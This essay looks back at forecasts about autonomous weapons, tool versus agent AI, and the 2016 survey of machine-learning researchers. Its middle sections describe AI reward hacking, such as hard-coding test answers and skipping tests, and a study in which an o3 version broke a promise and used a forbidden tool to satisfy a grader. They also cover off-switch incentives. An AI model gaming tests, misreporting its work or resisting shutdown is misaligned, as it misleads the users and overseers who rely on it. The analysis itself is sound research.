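Long-range drones are also now mass-produced. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), Ukraine makes an average of 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year, and plans to more than triple that. Planners normally give such drones a destination before launch, so the figure supports the forecast about numbers but is little evidence that weapons choose their own targets.

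The arms race is real, though the conventional invasion of Ukraine did more to start it than any breakthrough in an AI laboratory. It has drawn in people from the technology industry. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the work in Ukraine of Perennial Autonomy, a military startup founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Schmidt calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, though he has a commercial interest in that view because he sells AI-enabled drones.

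Islamic State modified hobby quadcopters to drop grenades around the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but its members flew them by remote control. There is no confirmed terrorist attack with a weapon that chose its own victims. The letter gave no date for this step, so its forecast could still prove correct. There is also no confirmed case of a swarm finding named individuals by their faces, the film's central idea. In Ukraine, small drones chase and kill individual people, but a pilot has usually picked out the target on a screen.

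### The treaty talks

The signatories thought a ban was possible, though they did not predict one, and they pointed to the treaty on blinding laser weapons. States adopted that treaty in 1995 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and they have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2014. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

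The latest attempt to start negotiations on a binding protocol, which Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed, failed in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered the technology.

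*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

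Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. This worked for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. However, neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the leading developers. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up, because no army depended on them.

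### Was the fear exaggerated?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, responded to *Slaughterbots* in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. He argued that the film's plot required several unlikely conditions to hold at once. Governments would have to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction and then fail to keep them from terrorists. The terrorists would have to be capable of large coordinated attacks, and nobody would have an effective defence. Scharre thought that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones.

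The record partly supports this. No such terrorist attack has happened, and both armies in Ukraine hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles. But these defences have not stopped small drones from dominating the battlefield. Governments have also built explosive drones in enormous numbers as ordinary ammunition, which makes it harder to keep others from getting the parts and skills.

Another objection was that autonomous weapons might protect civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save themselves. The letter's signatories agreed that machines could reduce casualties for the side that owned them and that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians, but they worried that leaders who risked fewer of their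 own soldiers would go to war more readily.

Civilians in Ukraine have not become safer as drones have multiplied. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured by all weapons, including missiles, in October 2026, 95 percent more than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) attributes 562 of September's 2,433 civilian casualties, just under a quarter, to short-range drones. It does not separate piloted drones from autonomous ones, so these numbers cannot be used to judge which kind is worse for civilians.

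A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians in the Kherson region with short-range drones, whose operators could see their victims on live video. These attacks weaken the idea that a human pilot is a sufficient safeguard. Arkin might take them as evidence that people are bad at upholding the laws of war. But a commander who orders pilots to attack civilians could also set software to do so, and Arkin's robot would help only if its owner wanted it restrained.

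### Why this forecast did better than the household robot

Drones needed far less new engineering than a robot that could tidy a kitchen. A quadcopter has four motors, a battery, a camera and a small computer that keeps it level, and hobbyists could already buy one in 2015. Because it flies through mostly empty air and touches only its target, it doesn't need the dexterity that household work demands. It did need software to recognise objects in images, and deep learning had just improved such software.

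Armies also tolerate more failure than households do. An attack drone flies once, and a model that misses half the time can still be worth buying, because the army loses only a few hundred dollars on each failure and can send another. If the drone hits the wrong person, the harm falls on someone other than the army that launched it. A household robot has to work thousands of times around children and pets, and its owner would not keep it for long if it broke a plate every day.

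The war then created a demand for drones that no home appliance could match. Governments bought drones in bulk, and crews reported within days what worked and what the enemy had learned to jam. Jamming gave designers a strong reason to move decisions from the pilot to the machine.

None of these advantages, including cheap airframes and tolerance for high losses, helps much with choosing targets, the task that separates an autonomous weapon from a guided one. To choose a lawful target, software must tell a soldier from a farmer, or an active fighter from one who is trying to surrender, in places its designers have never seen. An army that cares little about mistaken targets can still deploy the weapon without solving this problem.

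## Tools, assistants and agents

The argument over autonomous weapons was largely about how much a machine should decide for itself, and during the 2010s researchers had much the same argument about software without a body. Some expected powerful AI to answer questions and leave any action to people. Others expected it to act before long, either because its owners would want it to or because any program that planned well enough would behave like an agent.

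### The case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in May 2012. He was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the small research charity where Yudkowsky worked. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman agent goals that suited humanity before anyone built one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design.

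Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have, and differ only in the next step. An agent carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and lets a person decide.

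Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that choosing an action seemed separable from carrying it out, so programmers could leave out the second step. He was not highly confident that the two steps could be separated, but he still concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, and that such a tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent later. Some people had told him that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

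Yudkowsky disputed both premises in a reply that year. He pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. He also thought that "display the result" hid a hard problem, because a tool has to choose among many possible explanations and needs a standard for a good one. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check the claim by reading the sequence. If the standard were whether people found the explanation convincing, the tool would favour persuasive answers over true ones.

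*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, added a simpler argument. The best plan for a tool's owner makes the best use of the owner's resources, which include the AI itself. A tool that looks for the best plan may therefore recommend that its owner let it act. An owner who refuses gives up the plan that the tool ranks highest.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this. He had guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and the difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), he explained that he had dropped this view as he got to know the field. He was retracting a view about what the experts knew, which left open whether tools would be the normal form of AI.

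### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the dangers of four AI designs. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals without further orders. The fourth design was Karnofsky's tool, which was meant not to be an agent. Bostrom did not forecast which design would come first.

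An oracle is the easiest of these to confine, and people can easily check some of its answers. If it gives the factors of a large number, for example, they can multiply them together. But a confined oracle could still be dangerous. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists several of Bostrom's worries. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or use its answers to make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. People could also misuse an oracle that worked perfectly.

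Bostrom objected that a sufficiently capable tool would search an enormous range of possible solutions and might find plans its makers had never imagined, including plans to deceive people or seize resources. He therefore expected a tool's safety advantage to shrink as its abilities grew.

### Economic pressure on tools

Gwern's 2016 essay, since revised, predicted that users would systematically prefer agents unless they were considerably worse than tools. The economic part of its argument starts from Amdahl's law. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human overseer causes half of a trading system's delay, better software can at most double the system's speed. Each improvement in the rest of the system therefore makes removing the person more attractive.

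People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick. Customers also usually want an outcome and see advice as a substitute for it. A driver, for example, would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions.

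Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. The argument depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is useless, and Gwern acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow adoption.

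### Comprehensive AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thought both sides had the wrong picture of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) observed that AI research itself consists of tasks. He argued that specialised systems could automate those tasks one by one, and the field would improve faster and faster without any single machine rewriting itself. General intelligence would then exist as a growing collection of services, including one for developing new services.

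In this model, agents are one product among many, not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". Drexler's example of a safe service was translation, where a system could surpass every human translator and have no plans for anything else. He predicted that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their practical value even as they became easier to build. One chapter is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He thought the services could still do harm by helping bad actors and making dangerous agents easier to develop.

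Drexler and Gwern disagreed mainly about the work of combining services to get a result. Drexler thought human guidance of that work added value, while Gwern thought it was a drawback that competition would remove.

### Robots as teaching examples

Technical researchers of the time usually wrote about agents, and often drew them as robots. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident:

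- The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- It disables its own vision so that it finds no messes.
- It cannot ask a person about every object on the floor, and must work out that a stray phone isn't rubbish like a candy wrapper.
- It experiments with mopping and puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

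Amodei and colleagues used the robot to make the problems concrete. They also discussed advertising software and video games, and they expected such problems to grow as agents became more complex and autonomous. But they shared some of Karnofsky's intuition. They thought systems that only made recommendations to people had "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems with direct control could do damage that nobody could correct in time.

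*The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical treatment of shutdown by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), also describes a robot. The robot wants to benefit a person but is unsure what the person values. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6. The incentive to leave the off switch alone is the value of waiting minus the value of the next-best option, or 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative when the person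 is rational, and is positive whenever the robot gives some chance to both good and bad outcomes.

Human error weakens the result. If the person in this example chooses wrongly 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 3 and is still the best option. At 40 percent, waiting is worth only 2, no better than acting at once. A robot that is certain it knows best has no reason to wait for anyone fallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases, such as a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which they say should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related result that a robot dealing with people of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

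The mathematics of this game would apply equally to a robot or a program on a server. The more serious limitation is the assumption that the robot aims to benefit the person. Developers have not built language models around an explicit estimate of human values, so the theorem does not show that such a model will accept being switched off.

A memorable example from 2016 involved real software in a simulated world. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent's score was on average about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

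### Reward hacking without a body

The boat and the robot that disables its vision are both examples of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The cleaning robot's designer wants a clean office but cannot measure cleanliness directly, so the robot gets a reward when its camera shows no mess. The robot can get this reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the camera. If covering the camera takes less effort and the robot happens to do it during training, reinforcement learning will make that behaviour more likely.

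A coding agent can fail in the same way. Its designer wants a working program but can't read every line, so the designer rewards the agent when the program passes a set of automatic tests. The tests correspond to the camera, and faults in the program correspond to the mess on the floor. Suppose one test checks that a function returns the correct tax on three incomes. The agent can write the tax calculation, or it can write a function that recognises those three incomes and returns the expected answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which the agent might tell the computer to skip the difficult tests.

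This behaviour is common in 2026. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write expected answers into their code, train models on the test data and play down problems in their work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to fool a scorer.

The problem also affects software without a body, because it comes from the gap between what designers want and what they can measure. Some of the robot's other problems changed more. The robot might put a mop in an outlet while experimenting, whereas developers can let a coding agent experiment on a disposable copy of a computer. The agent can still do lasting damage if they connect it to real files. Unlike the imaginary robot, it also has training data that includes a great deal about software tests and the people who cheat on them, so it doesn't have to discover how to cheat by accident.

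### From text prediction to agents

The systems that now hack their rewards began as programs that only continued a piece of text. Developers turned them into assistants and then into agents within about six years.

| Date | System | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Fluent continuation of a text |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Many tasks, from a description or a few examples |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Web searches to support its answers |
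| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Training to follow instructions |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Conversation, for the general public |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT | A loop in which a model sets and pursues its own subtasks |
| September 2024 | o1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| October 2024 | Claude with computer use | Control of a screen, mouse and keyboard |
| 2025 | Claude Code and ChatGPT agent | Long tasks in code and on the web |

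Developers used human feedback to turn language models from predictors into assistants. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly. In the retrospective *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, notes that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

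Safety researchers did much of this work. Ngo recalls that people at OpenAI justified WebGPT as a way to make models more honest, and quotes a colleague who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI had thus let a model take a few actions in a browser before it released ChatGPT, and it made ChatGPT partly by removing those actions, so whether a model was a tool or an agent was already a product decision.

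Developers make an agent by connecting the model to other software. The model writes a command, such as a request to open a file, in an agreed format. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the model's text, then the model writes its next command. Early agents often got stuck or lost track of the task. Reinforcement learning on many tasks with checkable results made agents more reliable.

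AI agents have become able to finish longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. In March 2025 it estimated that the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As of December 2026, the strongest public agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They succeed less often on messy work that a computer can't check.

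### Does reinforcement learning produce reward-seekers?

The online post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI announced o1, argued that the return of reinforcement learning (RL) was bad for safety. It argued that models trained only to predict text were relatively safe because they imitated people and were not trained to plan ahead. RL rewards planning and gives more weight to the final result than to the honesty of the written reasoning that leads to it.

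Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure one form of this danger, reward-seeking. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the process that scores the model's work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to get reward behaves the same as one that acts to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

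The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing a loop in code, while users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used the first style. If the first copy used it much more, the model was following the grader over the user. The reversal matters because training on documents about a coding style could by itself make a model use that style more.

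They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

A test of honesty produced a larger effect. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and was then given a task it could not complete without that tool. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

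The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. When they trained models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the test identified the right authority on short programming tasks. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

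The main finding comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that companies give a model before release, so the figures don't show how often a public product would break a promise. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Awareness of a grader doesn't imply reward-seeking, since a model can notice a grader and still do what the user wants.

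### How the forecasts did

Karnofsky's default picture of AI as a tool fitted ChatGPT in 2022 but not the products that followed. He had imagined that people who built agents would be defying conventional wisdom to gain power, but the leading companies built them openly and customers paid for them. His separation between choosing and acting survives in coding agents that ask permission before they run a command. But a language model contains no readable list of options and scores, so it lacks the transparency he expected from a tool. Policy analysts still use the idea, and RAND has modelled the economics of a "Tool World" against those of an "Agent World".

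Yudkowsky was right that judging answers requires a standard, and that a standard based on human approval can reward the wrong thing. He was too pessimistic about how much people could achieve without solving the problem mathematically. Companies trained models on human ratings, and those models were flawed but useful to hundreds of millions of people.

Bostrom's categories are still useful for describing AI systems. A chatbot is close to an oracle, and a coding agent that finishes a job and waits for another is close to a genie. Nobody has given an AI the open-ended mandate of a sovereign.

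Gwern's economic forecast was the most accurate of the group. Companies were selling general agents within about two years of ChatGPT's release, for the reasons Gwern gave. The argument about intelligence did less well, because the biggest advance came from models that passively predicted a fixed body of text and chose none of their own training data. The ability to act came later.

Drexler was right that AI could take over much of AI research without one machine redesigning itself, and companies do sell AI as a service. But he expected specialised systems. Four years later, he acknowledged that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Customers also found such agents more valuable than his chapter title suggested.

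Critics of early safety research often add, with some justification, that it prepared for the wrong kind of machine, an agent that starts knowing nothing and learns everything from reward. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, Daniel Filan recalls that many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to look more like AlphaGo. Seven of the 17 interviewees expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of the day, with additions to help it make and carry out plans, while four expected something quite different.

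Not everyone shared this expectation. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argued for work on "prosaic" AI, which developers would build from existing methods without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano's expectation has proved correct. AlphaGo is also an imperfect example of learning from scratch, because it studied human games before it improved through reinforcement learning. Today's agents combine the same two stages on a much larger scale.

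The order of those stages mattered because a model that has read human writing has a good idea of what people mean by a clean office before it receives its first reward for cleaning one. This removes some of the old worry that a machine would misunderstand its instructions. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives the properties of language models as a main reason for growing less worried over the previous five years, but offers a guess that only 10 to 20 percent of the work of making AI safe is done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40 to 50 percent to 5 to 8 percent in January 2026, though the article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

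However, a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model understands the request, reasons that it should satisfy the grader, and answers 4.

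## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Karnofsky, Bostrom and Gwern argued about what form powerful AI would take, but they seldom said when it would arrive. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers when they expected it. Their questionnaire also listed 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Some of these need a robot and others need only software, so the answers show which kind the researchers expected first.

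### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied. Compared with a sample of those who did not reply, the respondents had fewer citations (about 2,700 on average, against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. They also acknowledged that the two conferences represent machine learning, not all of AI. Researchers who designed robot hands, for example, might well have published elsewhere.

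Each respondent dated only four randomly chosen milestones, so between 24 and 52 people considered each one. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading, well-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. This makes the forecasts hard to grade, because a public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried.

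Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10 percent, a 50 percent and a 90 percent chance of being feasible. For proving publishable theorems, the median answers were 10, 50 and 90 years, or 2026, 2066 and 2106. The other half gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to get a combined forecast.

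The two halves often gave different answers when they should have agreed. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists their answers separately. For folding laundry, the first half expected the chance to reach 90 percent after 10 years, while the second half put the chance within 10 years at 55 percent.

### Forty-five years or 122

The survey's most quoted result involved a much larger disagreement, between two forecasts. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this an even chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the forecast gave that an even chance within 122 years.

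These dates are in the wrong order. A machine that is better at every task is better at the tasks in every job, so the automation of all jobs can't come later.

The order of the questions probably explains much of the gap. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the second group first estimated dates for the automation of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for it, before answering the question about all jobs. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median was 100 years for the last occupation and 90 for all jobs. People who had just thought of one very hard job seem to have stayed close to its date, while those who read about "every task" had no such case in mind. Only the first group was told to assume that science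 would continue without major disruption, but this difference seems too small to account for a gap of 77 years.

Neither figure is much evidence of the form researchers expected AI to take. "Every task" includes folding laundry, so a machine needs a body to meet either definition. A researcher who expected brilliant software in 20 years and capable robots in 60 would have had to answer 60.

The survey's questions about danger did not depend on robots. Respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who later helped make *Slaughterbots*, that the main concern with advanced AI is its ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of goals that don't match human values. Seventy percent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad"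 long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction.

### Three tasks for robots and 29 for software

Only three of the 32 milestones required a robot. The table lists those three and five of the software milestones, with the median estimate of the number of years from mid-2016 until each had a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Task, in the survey's words | Form | Even chance | Position in December 2026 |
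|---|---|---|---|
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Physical | 5.5 years (late 2021) | Not shown at that speed |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with "a bipedal robot body" | Physical | 10 years (2026) | Feasible in April 2026 |
| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | Physical | 10 years (2026) | Not shown |
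| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | Software | 10 years (2026) | Met in 2021 |
| "Write an essay for a high-school history class" that would get "high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | Software | 7 years (2023) | Met in 2023 |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | Software | 35 years (2051) | Met in 2025 |
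| Write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | Software | 30 years (2046) | No confirmed case |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for the top journals of 2016, and think up the theorems as well | Software | 50 years (2066) | Mostly met in 2026 |

The respondents did not treat tasks for robots as especially difficult. The median date for the 29 software tasks was 10 years away, the same as for running a race or building with LEGO, and respondents expected AI to do laundry before it could write simple Python code. The median answer was exactly 10 years for 15 of the 32 tasks, so respondents seem to have used "10 years" to mean "fairly hard" rather than calculating a separate date for each task.

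Some of these tasks were narrower than they sound. For the Python milestone, the system had to write the program from only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in North America whose problems are so hard that many entrants score close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90.

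The lack of an AI-written bestseller is only weak evidence about whether AI has reached the milestone. The milestone requires a story good enough for the bestseller list, but sales also depend on the author's fame and the publisher's marketing, so an AI might write such a book and sell few copies.

The LEGO prediction is a clearer miss so far. Robots have assembled small brick structures, but nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose robot that can build any boxed set from the printed instructions. The task requires reading diagrams, finding the right piece in a pile and pressing small parts together with the right force, sometimes thousands of times.

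### A robot outruns the fastest people

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot ran the Beijing half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) in 50 minutes 26 seconds, an average of about 11 minutes 57 seconds for every 5 kilometres. That pace was faster than Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia's when he set a men's 5-kilometre road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds in 2021, and faster than Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda's when he ran 5,000 metres on a track in 12 minutes 35 seconds in 2020.

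The survey described a different event, a 5-kilometre race against the fastest human runners. But the question was whether a leading laboratory could build a robot to win it within a year, and a robot that can hold this pace for a half-marathon should be able to win over 5 kilometres. The wording doesn't require the robot to find its own way, so a remote-controlled one would count.

The median forecast was 10 years from mid-2016, and the robot ran about two months before the 10 years were up. The combined forecast, which includes the more cautious half of the respondents, was 11.8 years, or early 2028. Both forecasts were good, though they looked bad for most of the decade. They still seemed likely to fail in spring 2025, when the winning robot at the Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes, or about 38 minutes for every 5 kilometres, a slow jog.

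### The theorem milestone and the Riemann hypothesis

The forecast for theorems was off by decades. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

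The proof easily meets the milestone's quality requirement, since any top journal of 2016 would have wanted the result. It only partly meets the requirement that the machine work "autonomously". Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof does not meet the requirement that the machine generate the theorem, because Bernhard Riemann had stated it as a conjecture 167 years earlier.

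There were several other AI proofs in 2026, and one alone can't show that AI proves theorems "routinely". In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. The startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to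 The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

People had posed all of these problems, so the clause about generating theorems has the least support. It is also the part many mathematicians care about most. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably also think up and prove many smaller statements, but it is less certain that top journals would publish them.

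It is reasonable to consider the milestone mostly met, about 40 years before its median date. The respondents' median answer gave it a 10 percent chance by 2026, so it arrived around the time they considered possible but unlikely. The Putnam forecast was worse by this measure, because its 10 percent date was 2031 and AI reached that milestone in 2025. The two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. They put a 10 percent chance of publishable research five years before a 10 percent chance of winning a student contest, perhaps because different people answered the two questions.

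### Levermore's score

In February 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 forecasts with a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

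Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the milestones had happened, while the respondents had expected about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21. The score worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore moved every forecast later by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 when he moved them all earlier by the same factor. He concluded that the respondents had done a fairly good job. He judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

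Six software milestones account for about 70 percent of the total penalty behind the 0.21. All six had a 10 percent forecast and had happened by 2023: writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, making a video from a new angle, explaining a computer's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest answer that respondents had given. They gave simple Python code a 10 percent chance at 3 years and a 50 percent chance at 10, so he counted the forecast at 5.5 years as 10 percent. (He used 5.5 years, a year less than the time that had passed, because "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work.) Since the milestone had happened, its penalty was 0.9 squared, or 0.81. The rounding exaggerates these errors, as Levermore acknowledged, because a forecast between 10 and 50 percent would have produced a smaller penalty.

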